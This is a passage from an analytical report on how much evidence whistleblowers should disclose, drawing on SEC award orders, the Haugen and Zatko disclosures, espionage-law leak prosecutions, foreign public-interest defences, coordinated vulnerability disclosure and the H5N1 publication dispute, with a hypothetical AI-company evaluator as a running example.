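The SEC awards whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in cases with sanctions of more than $1 million. In fiscal 2025 it awarded more than $60 million to 48 people and denied awards to 275. These figures do not measure how often that year's tips succeeded, because cases can take years and many end without large sanctions.

The award orders are more informative, although the SEC removes names and most of the facts before publishing them. They describe only successful cases, so they cannot show how often a tip failed because it contained too little evidence or too much.

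In SEC Release 104143, from September 2025, the whistleblower mainly helped staff understand and find evidence. According to the SEC's summary, this person explained complicated transactions among many entities, identified key witnesses and documents, and helped staff prepare subpoenas and targeted requests, saving them a significant amount of time. The SEC had not yet collected any money from the case, so it had nothing to pay the whistleblower.

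Other whistleblowers received awards for similar help. In Release 104145, an SEC *Order Determining Whistleblower Award Claim* (2025) issued the same day, the Commission rewarded someone who had alerted it to misconduct and given staff an interview. The published text does not mention any documents, though the redacted parts might. Zuckerman Law quotes an order for a $28 million award that credited the whistleblower with giving an interview, testifying and identifying a key witness.

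Documents mattered much more in Release 84046, the SEC's *Order Determining Whistleblower Award Claims* (2018). Two whistleblowers had sent specific and detailed tips about the same company. The first came forward when the investigation had run into numerous obstacles, and supplied "a wealth of documents that saved the Commission considerable time and resources". The SEC called this person's information and assistance critical to advancing the investigation and awarded them more than $39 million. The second, who came forward more than a year and a half later, received more than $15 million.

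This is strong evidence that documents can rescue a case, but they were not the only reason for the larger award, as the first whistleblower also traveled at their own expense to meet staff several times. The order does not specify how many documents staff received or whether fewer would have been enough. In the compliance officer's June 2026 case, the SEC also credited "key nonpublic documents" with significantly advancing the investigation, according to Outten & Golden, but the officer's prompt warning had started it.

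Sometimes a document is useful only in combination with what another person knows. In Release 103808, an SEC *Order Determining Whistleblower Award Claims* (2025), the head of an investment firm had restricted information so that nobody else could see the firm's finances accurately. Two employees got around this by working together, and showed that the firm had misrepresented one of its main projects. They gave interviews and key documents to SEC staff, and received more than $4.5 million. A strict necessity test could work badly in such a firm, because an employee who sees only some of the information may not know which of her documents matter.

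An employee can also send documents after her first report. In Release 103471, another SEC *Order Determining Whistleblower Award Claim* (2025), a whistleblower's alert led staff to open an investigation, and the whistleblower then provided supporting documents. The award was about $1.3 million. Reporting first lets staff explain what they need before the whistleblower risks sending more, but it works only if she can still get the files.

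Sending a large quantity of material does not earn an award by itself. JD Supra describes a claimant who said they had given the SEC more than 200 files, including mortgage documents, tax papers and death certificates. The Commission denied the award because the claimant did not link the files to any particular tip, so the case does not mean that 200 well-organized files would have been too many.

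### What 30 well-known whistleblowers knew

The SEC's orders cover only people who reported to that agency. Beri and Baker looked more widely, drawing 30 cases at random from lists kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project. They recorded 58 facts about each case, relying mainly on interviews and reports from established news organizations, and usually spent between 90 minutes and three hours on each.

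Beri and Baker give no figures on the evidence that the whistleblowers supplied. They do report that at least 90% of the whistleblowers had what they call "complete" knowledge, meaning that they understood the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing but not necessarily every detail. A person with that knowledge may be able to guide investigators as the whistleblower in Release 104143 did, but the finding does not show that such knowledge would have been enough without documents.

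At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. Half went first to someone inside the organization, but at least 83% made their last report to someone outside it. At least 40% had doubted that anyone would act. An employee whose manager has already ignored her might reasonably send a regulator more evidence than she gave the manager.

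At least 87% of the whistleblowers in the study seemed to have a moral motive, while 27% had a financial one. Beri and Baker nevertheless recommend that an AI whistleblower office pay rewards, partly because only four people in their sample had used a process that could have paid them. None of their ten recommendations concerns how much evidence to send. Beri and Baker do suggest that the office could advise people who are unsure whether they have reasonable cause to believe there was a violation. The same advisers could help employees choose what to attach.

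A good tip can still fail if the regulator does not understand it. Harry Markopolos, one of the few outsiders in the sample, repeatedly warned the SEC about Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, but the agency did not uncover the fraud before it collapsed in 2008. Beri and Baker also cite criticism that the SEC's whistleblower program has had only 30 to 50 employees to sort tens of thousands of tips a year. More documents would not necessarily solve either problem, and they could give the staff even more to sort.

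### Does the SEC limit how much a whistleblower may send?

Neither the SEC's guidance on handling tips nor its award rules require whistleblowers to send only necessary documents. The SEC can reduce an award if the whistleblower delayed reporting, took part in the misconduct or interfered with the company's internal reporting system, but its grounds for reduction don't include sending too much. The agency also bars people from the program for making three or more frivolous award claims, as it did to five claimants in fiscal 2025, but this penalty doesn't depend on the size of a tip.

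The main exclusions concern what the information is and how the whistleblower got it. The SEC's rules exclude privileged communications and information that a US court finds the whistleblower obtained by violating criminal law. The evaluator could therefore lose her award for hacking into a colleague's account to get one page, but not merely for sending 500 pages from files she used every day.

OpenAI employees relied on the ban on restrictive agreements in Rule 21F-17, which the SEC adopted in 2011. The rule forbids any action to impede a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, so even threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement can violate it. It exempts certain agreements that protect privileged information about legal representation. If an employee contacts the SEC, the rule also lets staff talk to them without first asking the company's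 lawyers for consent.

Rule 21F-17 does not mention copying files, so a company could still say that it punished an employee for copying them, not for reporting. She could reply that SEC staff often need documents and that punishing her for supplying them impedes her. The rule does not settle that argument, and a court might still apply the tests from *Niswander* or *Cafasso* to her copying. The SEC also advises whistleblowers to keep a copy of everything they submit, which could leave an employee in a difficult position if her employer demands its files back, as Unum did with Timothy Loftus.

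A whistleblower may want to send less to protect her identity. Federal law generally forbids the SEC to disclose information that could reasonably reveal who she is, but the company might work out who sent a file that only three people could open. The 2026 manual makes this risk harder to judge. Before SEC staff recommend charges, they normally send the company a "Wells notice", which gives it a chance to respond. According to Debevoise, staff should now tell the company about important evidence it may not know of and make reasonable efforts to show it the relevant parts of their file, subject to confidentiality. The firm thinks it is unclear whether staff will withhold only what a whistleblower gave them or anything that might identify her.

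For her first report to the SEC, the evaluator would probably do best to send the written account with summaries and short extracts (package 2). She could add that she knows where the transcripts and test code are, and let staff decide whether to ask for them. If she fears that the company will delete the results, she should tell staff, who can send the company a letter asking it to preserve its records. According to Debevoise, these letters should now also cover messaging apps and personal devices. But a letter would alert the company to the investigation, and it could not physically stop anyone from deleting a file. If the evaluator had good reason to expect deletion, she would have a stronger case for sending the full record of the failed test at once.

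## How much did Frances Haugen and Peiter Zatko disclose?

Frances Haugen disclosed about 22,000 pages of Facebook's internal documents in 2021. The next year Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former head of security, sent American regulators about 200 pages. Whistleblower Aid, a nonprofit legal organization, represented both, and both told the SEC that their company had misled investors. The cases are similar enough to compare a large disclosure with a small one fairly directly.

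| | Haugen (Facebook, 2021) | Zatko (Twitter, 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | About 22,000 pages, which her lawyers used in at least ten complaints | An 84-page report and about 40 exhibits, or about 200 pages in all |
| Main evidence | Facebook's internal research | His own account, with some emails, reports and presentations |
| Technical detail | Research findings and descriptions of how Facebook ranked and removed posts | Figures on staff access, outdated software and security incidents |
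| Recipients | The SEC, Congress and journalists | The SEC, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Department of Justice and Congress |
| Redaction | Reporters saw the two later complaints in redacted copies | Congress received a redacted report, which reporters then obtained |
| Legal consequences | Facebook apparently never sued her | Twitter had fired him before he went to the government |
| Official response | A congressional hearing, but no known SEC result | A congressional hearing and a reported FTC review, but no known finding |

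### Haugen's complaints

Haugen, a data scientist, secretly copied the documents before she left Facebook in May 2021. Fortune (2021) put the number at thousands of pages, or perhaps tens of thousands, while WBUR's *Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen's quest to make the internet safer* (2023) puts it at 22,000. According to a profile in TIME, many other employees had access to the same documents, which would help her if a court asked how she obtained them.

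Haugen's lawyers first filed at least eight complaints with the SEC, each on one subject, so its staff did not have to search 22,000 pages for wrongdoing. CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint* lists the subjects as the 2020 election and the January 6 attack on the Capitol, hate speech, teenagers' mental health, human trafficking, the promotion of misinformation, lenient treatment of prominent users, ethnic violence abroad, and the audience figures Facebook gave advertisers. Much of this conduct may have been lawful, so the lawyers argued in each complaint that Facebook had misled investors about it.

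Haugen's lawyers compared Facebook's public statements with its internal records. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, told Congress in March 2021 that he did not believe his platform harmed children. The lawyers cited internal research in which 13.5% of teenage girls on Instagram said it worsened thoughts of suicide and self-injury, and 17% said it worsened eating problems. This complaint was only five pages long, according to a legal analysis in Just Security.

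In the replies CBS News published, Facebook disputed what the research meant but did not claim the documents were fake. An Instagram spokesperson said that on 11 of 12 well-being issues, teenage girls who struggled with the issue also said Instagram made it better rather than worse. Michigan Public (2021) reports that the company also issued a long statement objecting to how the press had described this research.

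The two sides also used different measures of hate speech. Haugen's lawyers quoted an internal estimate that Facebook acted against about 2% of the hate speech on the platform. Guy Rosen, a Facebook vice president, answered that the prevalence of hate speech had fallen to 0.05%. Both figures could be right, because the first is the share of hate speech Facebook acted on and the second is how common hate speech was. An investigator with the complete studies could check whether either side had quoted them selectively. This is a good reason to send the most important documents whole, but not to send everything else.

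In February 2022, Haugen's lawyers filed two more complaints, about misinformation on climate change and covid-19. The Washington Post's *Frances Haugen's lawyers accuse Facebook of misleading investors* relied on redacted copies. The new complaints used documents she had taken the year before, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen Files More Complaints with SEC*. By then she could not have gone back for more. In 2021, a strict necessity test might have counted any pages used only in these later complaints as unnecessary.

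Haugen had also given documents to *The Wall Street Journal*, and many other outlets later published stories based on them, according to Nieman Lab. Giving documents to the newspaper was legally the riskiest part of her disclosure. The federal trade secret immunity would not have covered it. Her lawyer, John Tye, told CBS News that the Dodd-Frank Act protected her from lawsuits, but according to another Fortune (2021) article, Facebook could take legal action if it said she had stolen confidential information.

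Facebook apparently chose not to sue, so no court decided whether Haugen had needed to copy so much. *The Power of One*, a review of her memoir in Australian Book Review, says she "walked away relatively unscathed" and credits the lawyers, journalists, politicians and others who supported her. An employee without that support could not assume that her company would also choose not to sue.

### Zatko's report

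Zatko, also known as Mudge, joined Twitter in November 2020. Twitter fired him on 19 January 2022 and immediately cut off his access to its systems. His lawyers' report to the government, Whistleblower Aid's *Protected Disclosures of Federal Trade Commission Act* (2022), states that he then spent at least 150 unpaid hours documenting the security problems and what he considered fraud. He worked on his personal computer, largely from memory, and sent Twitter a 27-page report correcting material he thought had misled its board. That report became an exhibit to his disclosure.

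Because Zatko worked from memory, his disclosure had gaps. He said that one of Twitter's tools blocked 10 to 12 million spam accounts a month, but according to a footnote, he could not remember whether the figure was monthly or weekly. He had also lost the detailed plans for a security program he had designed, so his lawyers named the program and told investigators that they should be able to get the plans easily.

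Zatko claimed that about half of Twitter's employees had privileged access to its live systems and user data. His lawyers put the workforce at about 8,000, 10,000 and 11,000 in different places. An exhibit taken from his own analysis gives an exact count for December 2021, when 3,995 of 7,714 employees had access. That count is more useful than the rounded figures because investigators could check it against company records.

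Zatko's lawyers wrote that he had included only internal documents that were relevant and "reasonably necessary" to show violations of law. They took the phrase from *Cafasso*, in which an employee had copied eleven gigabytes of files without opening them. A second set of lawyers checked every exhibit for privileged legal advice. Zatko said some emails showed executives deliberately misleading the board, but those emails were privileged, so he left them out and described the underlying facts. No court has tested whether his selection met the *Cafasso* standard, but his lawyers had prepared an answer in case Twitter challenged it.

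Most of the technical detail was aggregate figures. For example, Zatko said that more than half of Twitter's 500,000 servers ran outdated or otherwise noncompliant software, and that over 30% of employees' computers had security updates turned off. An attacker would learn from these figures that Twitter was vulnerable, but not how to break into a particular server. His lawyers acknowledged that even this kind of disclosure can tip off criminals.

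The public version of Zatko's disclosure is marked "Further Redacted for Congress." Black boxes cover the names of directors, details of the data centers and much of the account of his last weeks at Twitter. He sent his evidence about foreign agents on Twitter's staff separately, to the Justice Department's national security division and the Senate Intelligence Committee. *The Twitter Whistleblower Documents* (Hendrix, 2022) lists what the press published: the cover letter, the redacted report and only two supporting documents.

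Zatko's written answers to senators also depended heavily on what he remembered and what colleagues had told him. Senators asked him whether Twitter could tell if an employee had improperly opened user data. He answered that it generally could not, and based this on people at the company repeatedly telling him there was no way to find out (Zatko 2022, *Questions for the Record*). A regulator would need system records or the engineers' own testimony to confirm this.

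In a statement quoted by CNN (2022), Twitter called Zatko's account a "false narrative" full of inconsistencies and inaccuracies, and said it lacked important context.

### Did Haugen need 22,000 pages?

Haugen took so much because she wanted to "get out enough that no one can question that this is real", as she says in *Whistleblower*, a CBS News interview transcript. An article in TIME supports her reasoning, noting that readers could see what Facebook's own safety teams had written, while Zatko was largely asking the public to trust him.

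This is a strong argument for supplying documents, but a weaker one for supplying 22,000 pages. The complaint about children rested on a few findings, which a regulator could have checked with a few complete studies. The volume mattered more for Haugen's allegation of a pattern across many parts of the company. It also let her lawyers file new complaints after she had left.

One objection to Haugen's disclosures is that they exposed her colleagues and secrets unrelated to any fraud. Anyone who copies internal research on this scale will probably pick up employees' names, candid remarks and plans unrelated to the allegations. But in its replies to CBS News, Facebook did not identify a colleague she had harmed or a secret that a competitor had used. This is limited evidence in her favor, since a company may not want to draw attention to a leaked secret.

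The danger to colleagues came mainly from giving the documents to journalists, since the SEC could have received all 22,000 pages without publishing any of them. Redaction reduces the danger when documents go beyond the regulator, but it cannot undo the original copying.

Zatko's case suggests that officials will pay attention to a much smaller disclosure. The Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing on his allegations in September 2022, and Democrats on the House Homeland Security Committee wrote a follow-up letter. A congressional aide told TIME that his disclosures would inform work on a privacy bill. But Zatko was a well-known security expert and a senior executive, and his report became public during Elon Musk's disputed attempt to buy Twitter. A junior employee who disclosed 200 pages might have received far less attention.

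It is harder to say which disclosure helped regulators more, because no official finding on either whistleblower's allegations is publicly known. The SEC would not tell CBS News whether it was investigating Facebook. The SEC, the FTC and the Justice Department also declined to comment on Zatko's report, according to a CNN story carried by KTVZ. A Washington Post story in the Press Herald cited two unnamed people who said that the FTC was reviewing his allegations. The FTC had announced a $150 million penalty against Twitter in May 2022, before he sent his report.

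### OpenAI's exit agreements

Some complaints need no technical material. In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, although he risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity. Sayidali and colleagues recount that OpenAI backed down after the press covered the agreements. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns.

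One or more anonymous whistleblowers also complained to the SEC that OpenAI's employment, severance and confidentiality agreements illegally discouraged reports to the government. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024) announced the complaint in July. The Washington Post (2024) reported that a related letter to the SEC's chair was seven pages long.

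The evidence for this kind of complaint is the contract itself, because a company can violate Rule 21F-17 just by imposing an agreement that impedes reports to the SEC. SEC staff could therefore assess the allegation by reading the agreements, without model weights, code or test results. An employee given an agreement to sign would not have to search the company's files for it.

Senator Chuck Grassley, who later introduced S. 1792, obtained the letter and wrote to OpenAI's chief executive about it on 1 August 2024 (Grassley, 2024). The SEC has brought cases against other companies under the same rule, one of which ended in an $18 million penalty, but no official result of the OpenAI complaint is publicly known.

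### Baig's complaint about WhatsApp

Attaullah Baig, who says he was WhatsApp's head of security, sued its owner, Meta, in 2025. He alleged that 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to user data and that hackers took over about 100,000 users' accounts a day. According to Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing*, Baig says Meta fired him less than two months after he told Zuckerberg that he had gone to the SEC. He says Meta cited poor performance.

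Baig relied on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law that protects employees of public companies who report certain kinds of fraud or breaches of SEC rules. Judge Laurel Beeler dismissed his case without prejudice on 23 March 2026, so the ruling did not bar him from trying again. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader's Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026), she found that he had not alleged enough facts to show that he had reported securities fraud, wire fraud or a violation of the SEC's rules on cybersecurity disclosures. Law360's *Baig v. Meta Platforms, Inc. et al* listed no later ruling as of June 2026.

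More technical detail would probably not have solved this problem. If accurate, Baig's figures described a serious security failure, but he had to connect it to a law that Sarbanes-Oxley covers. Haugen's lawyers made that connection by naming a public statement and quoting an internal document that seemed to contradict it. Baig could have looked for such statements in Meta's public filings without copying more company data. Beeler's ruling concerned Baig's protection from being fired, so it does not show whether his security claims were true or whether the SEC could use them.

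In July 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed another WhatsApp case, a class action accusing Meta and WhatsApp of violating users' privacy, because the whistleblowers' claims were too vague. National Law Review's *ANONYMOUS AND UNSUBSTANTIATED* (2026) explains that the plaintiffs relied on unnamed whistleblowers and gave no facts to show how those people knew what they claimed. A whistleblower can often supply such facts in a few sentences about her job and what she saw, without copying any documents.

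## Does the law treat bulk leaks differently from targeted ones?

A bulk disclosure is the release of a large amount of material that nobody selected item by item for its relevance to the wrongdoing. The most famous bulk disclosures involved government secrets, and secrecy laws contain some of the few rules that expressly limit how much a person may disclose. These laws would usually affect an AI employee only if her work involved state secrets, for example under a contract with an intelligence agency. But a legislature could borrow from them to limit technical disclosures.

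### Manning, Snowden and Winner

Under the American Espionage Act, a leaker can be guilty whether she passes on one document or a million. The number of documents can still affect the charges, the sentence and how the public judges the leak.

| | Chelsea Manning | Edward Snowden | Reality Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Army intelligence analyst | Contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA) | Translator for an NSA contractor |
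| Quantity | About 750,000 records, including 251,287 diplomatic cables and more than 91,000 logs from the war in Afghanistan | Disputed, both for what he took and for what he passed on | One intelligence report |
| Selection | Mostly whole databases | Disputed. He said he had evaluated every document he disclosed | A single report on Russian interference in the 2016 election |
| Recipient | WikiLeaks, which published much of the material online | Journalists, who chose what to publish | The Intercept, a news site |
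| Charges | 22, including theft, Espionage Act violations and aiding the enemy | Theft of government property and two Espionage Act charges | One Espionage Act charge |
| Sentence or status | 35 years, which President Obama cut to about seven | No trial. He has been in Russia since June 2013 and became a citizen in 2022 | Five years and three months, after a guilty plea |

It is still unclear how many files Snowden copied. An NSA official put the number at 1.7 million in 2013, and the House intelligence committee said in 2016 that he had removed more than 1.5 million. Snowden disputes such figures, which may include files he touched but did not keep. Estimates of how many he passed on are much lower. Keith Alexander, then the NSA's director, said in November 2013 that Snowden had shared between 50,000 and 200,000 documents with journalists. The agency could not see what he had handed over,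 so this was also an estimate.

### Why a single document can lead to prison

The main provision on leaks in the Espionage Act of 1917 makes it a crime to willfully give national defense information to someone not entitled to receive it, if the leaker has reason to believe the information could harm the United States or help a foreign country. Each count carries up to ten years in prison. The Act has no public-interest defense, so a defendant cannot win an acquittal by proving that her documents exposed a crime or that she released as few as possible. Judges generally treat good motives as irrelevant to guilt, though they can consider them at sentencing.

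Winner's sentence was the longest a federal civilian court had imposed for a leak to the media at that time. Daniel Hale, a former intelligence analyst, gave The Intercept at least 17 documents, many of them about drone warfare, and was sentenced to 45 months in 2021. He disclosed more than Winner and spent less time in prison, although the cases also differed in what the documents revealed.

In Manning's case, the volume of records gave prosecutors more to charge, but they could prove Espionage Act violations with a sample. Some of the Espionage Act charges covered small selections, such as a group of more than 20 records from a database of Iraq war logs. The theft charges covered whole databases, one of which held more than 380,000 records.

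Manning's original sentence was nearly seven times as long as Winner's. The amount Manning leaked is probably part of the reason, but Manning was also a soldier, tried by court-martial for many more offenses. When Obama reduced the sentence, he said it was disproportionate to what other leakers had received.

The number of files has also shaped the public argument about Snowden. The House committee objected that most of the files he took had nothing to do with Americans' privacy. His supporters can answer that a federal appeals court found in 2015 that the law did not authorise the bulk collection of Americans' phone records, an NSA program he had exposed. Both points can be true, and a necessity test would let a court protect his disclosure of that program while still holding him responsible for unrelated files. The Espionage Act gives courts no way to do this.

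### What intelligence employees may take to Congress

The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 gives intelligence employees and contractors a lawful way to bring secret information to Congress. It covers matters of "urgent concern", such as a serious abuse or violation of law in an intelligence activity involving classified information, but not differences of opinion about policy.

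The employee starts with an inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog. Under the procedure Congress set up in 1998, the inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to forward it to the House and Senate intelligence committees. If the inspector general does not forward the complaint, or forwards it inaccurately, the employee may contact the committees directly, but must first give notice and follow instructions for protecting the material.

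The Act limits who may receive her disclosures, as the federal trade secret immunity does, but not how much she may send. She can include classified evidence if she uses secure channels, because the recipients are allowed to see it.

An August 2019 complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine suggests that this route can work with very few documents. The complaint was nine pages long and relied heavily on what other officials had told its author. The author did not need to supply a record of the phone call it described, because the White House had its own. The inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it at first, after Justice Department lawyers advised that it did not meet the Act's definition of an urgent concern. Congress obtained it after a public dispute, and the House impeached Trump that December.

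Snowden had reasons to doubt that the same route would work for him. The 1998 Act contains no protection against retaliation, and later rules had added only weak protection for contractors by 2013. A secret court had also approved the phone records program, and the intelligence committees knew about it, so he would have been complaining to people who had already accepted it. These are good reasons to go outside the official route, but they don't explain why he needed to take so many files.

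### *Shayler* and the British proposal

David Shayler worked for MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, from 1991 to 1996. According to the House of Lords' judgment in *R v David Michael Shayler* (2002), he gave documents to journalists at *The Mail on Sunday*, which later returned 29 of them to the government. Most of these appeared to concern security and intelligence, and some were classified as top secret. Shayler said his disclosures were in the public interest. His lawyers argued that he wanted to draw attention to illegal and inefficient work that had put lives at risk.

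The trial judge and the Court of Appeal ruled that the Official Secrets Act 1989 gave Shayler no public-interest defense. LCCSA's *R v David Michael Shayler (2002)* (2002), a lawyers' case note, records that the Lords, then Britain's highest court, agreed and held that the Act was compatible with the right to freedom of expression. The Lords thought a former officer should seek official permission to disclose and could challenge a refusal in court. Another LCCSA note dates Shayler's conviction to 4 November 2002. The judge sentenced him to six months in prison.

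The Law Commission (2020), which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended a public-interest defense. The defendant would have to prove that both the subject of the disclosure and the way it was made were in the public interest. The amount disclosed is relevant to the second question. *Protection of official data*, a summary of the Commission's report, gives the example of a disclosure that does more damage than necessary because it includes thousands of documents of no public interest.

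The Law Commission's proposal is harder on defendants than the EU whistleblower directive, because a reasonable but mistaken belief that the disclosure was in the public interest would not be enough to protect them. The Commission also asked Parliament to consider raising the two-year maximum sentence for some offenses, partly because one leak can now contain terabytes of data. Alongside these changes, it proposed an independent commissioner who could investigate officials' complaints and compel agencies to cooperate.

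Parliament later considered a bill on espionage, but the Law Commission explained in its evidence that the bill did not substantively amend the 1989 Act and was not meant to implement the Commission's recommendations on public-interest disclosures.

### Rules that state a quantity limit

Canada treats quantity as one factor among several. Section 15 of the Government of Canada's *Foreign Interference and Security of Information Act* (2019), formerly the Security of Information Act, provides a public-interest defense for people who are permanently bound to secrecy. The defendant must have acted to reveal a crime that she reasonably believed someone had committed, or was about to commit, while working for the government. The court then weighs seven factors, including whether she disclosed "no more than is reasonably necessary" to reveal the crime or stop it. Someone who disclosed slightly more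 than necessary could still win if the crime was serious and the extra material did little harm.

A whistleblower must normally have gone to the authorities before disclosing anything to the public. The Act requires her to give "all relevant information" she has to the senior civil servant who runs her department, or to the deputy attorney general if that is not practical. If she gets no response within a reasonable time, she must take the same information to a national security review agency. The only exception is for a disclosure necessary to prevent death or grievous bodily harm. Canadian law therefore expects her to disclose much less to the public than to the authorities.

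Australia has a stricter rule for its federal officials. Under section 26 of the *Public Interest Disclosure Act 2013*, as it stood in August 2023, an official who has reported internally without an adequate result may in some cases go public, but may disclose no more than is "reasonably necessary to identify one or more instances" of wrongdoing. This limit is a condition of protection, so a court that applied it literally could deny protection to the whole disclosure because of a few extra documents. By contrast, Recital 91 of the EU directive denies protection only to the superfluous part.

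The Australian wording is awkward for a whistleblower trying to expose a pattern. She could argue that exposing fifty instances requires material on all fifty, while the government could reply that material on one would have been enough. According to the Parliament of Australia, the 2013 bill originally allowed disclosure of whatever was reasonably necessary "in the public interest". That would have given her more room to argue for a larger disclosure.

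Under a separate rule for emergencies, an official who reasonably believes there is a substantial and imminent danger to health, safety or the environment may disclose only what is necessary to alert the recipient to it. A warning that a reactor is about to fail might meet this test even if releasing the engineering file behind it would not. The official may skip or cut short the internal process only if exceptional circumstances justify it.

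Neither limit applies to an internal report or a disclosure to a lawyer. But the Act does not necessarily protect the gathering of evidence. Australian courts refused the tax official Richard Boyle immunity for things he did before making his report. Once an official has pointed to some evidence that a disclosure was protected, the Act makes the government prove that it was not, whereas in Canada the defendant has to prove her defense.

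The *Global Principles on National Security and the Right to Information* (2013), known as the Tshwane Principles, offer a third approach. Civil society groups and academic centers drafted them as nonbinding guidance for governments. Open Society Justice Initiative's *Understanding the Tshwane Principles* explains that the WikiLeaks disclosures and prosecutions of whistleblowers had drawn attention to the lack of clear standards.

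Principle 40 protects an official who goes public if, among other conditions, she disclosed only what was "reasonably necessary to bring to light the wrongdoing". But a note says that if she also released irrelevant documents, she should still be protected from retaliation unless the harm from the disclosure outweighs any public interest in it. The principles set no limit on the quantity of material in reports to independent oversight bodies, and say these bodies should have access to all the information they need. The principles also do not require the whistleblower to supply evidence.

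Principle 43 adds a public-interest defense for disclosures that do not meet these conditions, and quantity is one of its five factors. It might help someone like Manning if a court thought the most important records justified the harm done by the rest.

Disclosing only a small amount would not guarantee protection under the Canadian or Australian rules. A Canadian official who did what Winner did would have to show that she was exposing a crime by someone working for her own government, but the report Winner leaked described Russian interference. An Australian official could not make a protected public disclosure of the report, because section 26 excludes intelligence information in any quantity.

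### Can a sample prove a pattern?

The best argument for bulk disclosure is that some wrongdoing is visible only across many records. A single military log may describe one civilian death that looks like an accident. Iraq Body Count, a group that records civilian deaths, compared the Iraq war logs with its own data and estimated that the logs contained about 15,000 deaths nobody had publicly recorded, a figure that a handful of logs could not have supported. Officials can also dismiss a few documents as exceptions more easily than they can dismiss hundreds, such as the tax rulings Antoine Deltour disclosed.

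A whistleblower could instead supply a sample of the records and an index listing every record's date and type but not its contents. The index shows how many records exist, and a few hundred records drawn at random can show roughly how common a practice is. An investigator should choose the sample, because a whistleblower might pick the worst cases. Sometimes one document is enough. The first story based on Snowden's files relied on a single court order requiring Verizon to hand over its customers' phone records, which showed collection on a vast scale.

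This reply is convincing for reports to a regulator or inspector general with the power to demand the remaining records. It is weaker for disclosures to journalists, who usually cannot force a government to produce anything. Journalists could use a sample to estimate how many civilian deaths the army had failed to publish, but the sample would not identify most of the dead and could easily miss a rare kind of abuse. An index can also be dangerous if its titles name informants or secret operations.

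Suppose the fictional AI evaluator suspects that her company left dozens of failed tests out of its reports to a regulator. She could send a list of the test runs, with dates and file names, along with the records of two or three failures. The regulator could then choose other runs from the list and demand their results. If it could not do that in time, she would have a much stronger case for sending all the failed results. Even then, she would not need to include the company's successful tests of unrelated products.

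## Can a hazard be reported without the hazardous details?

Even a report containing only a few records is unsafe if one of them explains how to build a weapon. A whistleblower can often avoid this problem by stating that the danger exists, how she or her colleagues found it, how severe it is and who can confirm it, while leaving out the steps that would let a reader reproduce it.

Suppose a hotel employee discovers that a cheap homemade device opens the bedroom doors. He could report that he and the manager tried it on twelve doors on 3 May and that all twelve opened. The owners would then know how serious the problem was and whom to ask about it. A thief who read the report would learn that the device exists, but not how to build it.

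### Coordinated vulnerability disclosure

Software security researchers have practiced coordinated vulnerability disclosure for decades. They report a flaw privately to the software's vendor and give the vendor time to fix it before the details become public.

The vendor receives the most information, including the affected versions, the steps that trigger the flaw and often code that demonstrates it. If the vendor does not reply, or the flaw affects many companies' products, the finder can bring in a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University. The coordinator also receives the technical report, passes it to the affected vendors and helps them agree on a publication date. The public then gets an advisory that names the product, rates the severity and explains how to get the fix, usually without a working attack.

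Deadlines discourage vendors from using the secrecy to bury a problem. The CERT center normally publishes 45 days after it first tries to contact the vendor, whether or not a fix exists. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days. If they fix the flaw in time, it usually waits another 30 days before publishing technical details. In July 2025 the team also began a trial in which, about a week after reporting a flaw, it announces the affected product and the deadline but no technical details.

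This practice fits AI whistleblowing imperfectly. A software vendor often learns of the flaw from the finder, but an AI company that hid a failed test already has the full record, and the regulator is the one who needs the information. The threat to publish everything after a deadline also makes sense only if the vendor can remove the flaw with an update, and no update can make published instructions for a weapon harmless.

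### The H5N1 dispute

In autumn 2011 the U.S. government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review two unpublished papers on H5N1 bird flu. According to NIH's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication*, the researchers had introduced mutations that let the virus spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study how flu might behave in people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin led one team, and Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam led the other.

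In December the board recommended that the journals publish the papers without the details that would let someone repeat the work. It did not object to publishing the general conclusions. CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012) reports that the board was worried about bioterrorism and an accidental release of the viruses. More than 20 members defended the recommendation in *Nature* and *Science*. The Scientist's *Federal Biosecurity Panel Speaks* quotes their view that the potential harm of full publication "exceeded the benefits".

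Supporters of full publication argued that health officials needed the details to recognise dangerous changes in viruses circulating among birds. In February 2012 a World Health Organization meeting of 22 experts recommended publishing both papers in full, according to a New York Times article quoted by Emptywheel (2012). The experts had considered giving the missing details only to people who needed them, but thought nobody could set up such a system quickly enough under so many countries' laws.

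The board reversed its position after reviewing revised papers on 29 and 30 March. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12-to-6 vote for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after further revision. NIH attributed the change partly to clarifications in the papers, unpublished data on the spread of the virus and new security information. Both papers had appeared by the end of June.

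The reversal is weak evidence that the original request was wrong, because the board was judging different texts with more information, and a third of the voters still objected to one of them. It is better evidence that redaction works badly when the people who need the missing parts cannot get them. A regulator can solve this problem more easily than a scientific journal can, since it may need only a few specialists to read one company's records.

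The redaction would also have come too late to hide that the goal was achievable. News of the experiments had already spread, so a hostile scientist could learn this without reading either paper.

### What AI developers publish and withhold

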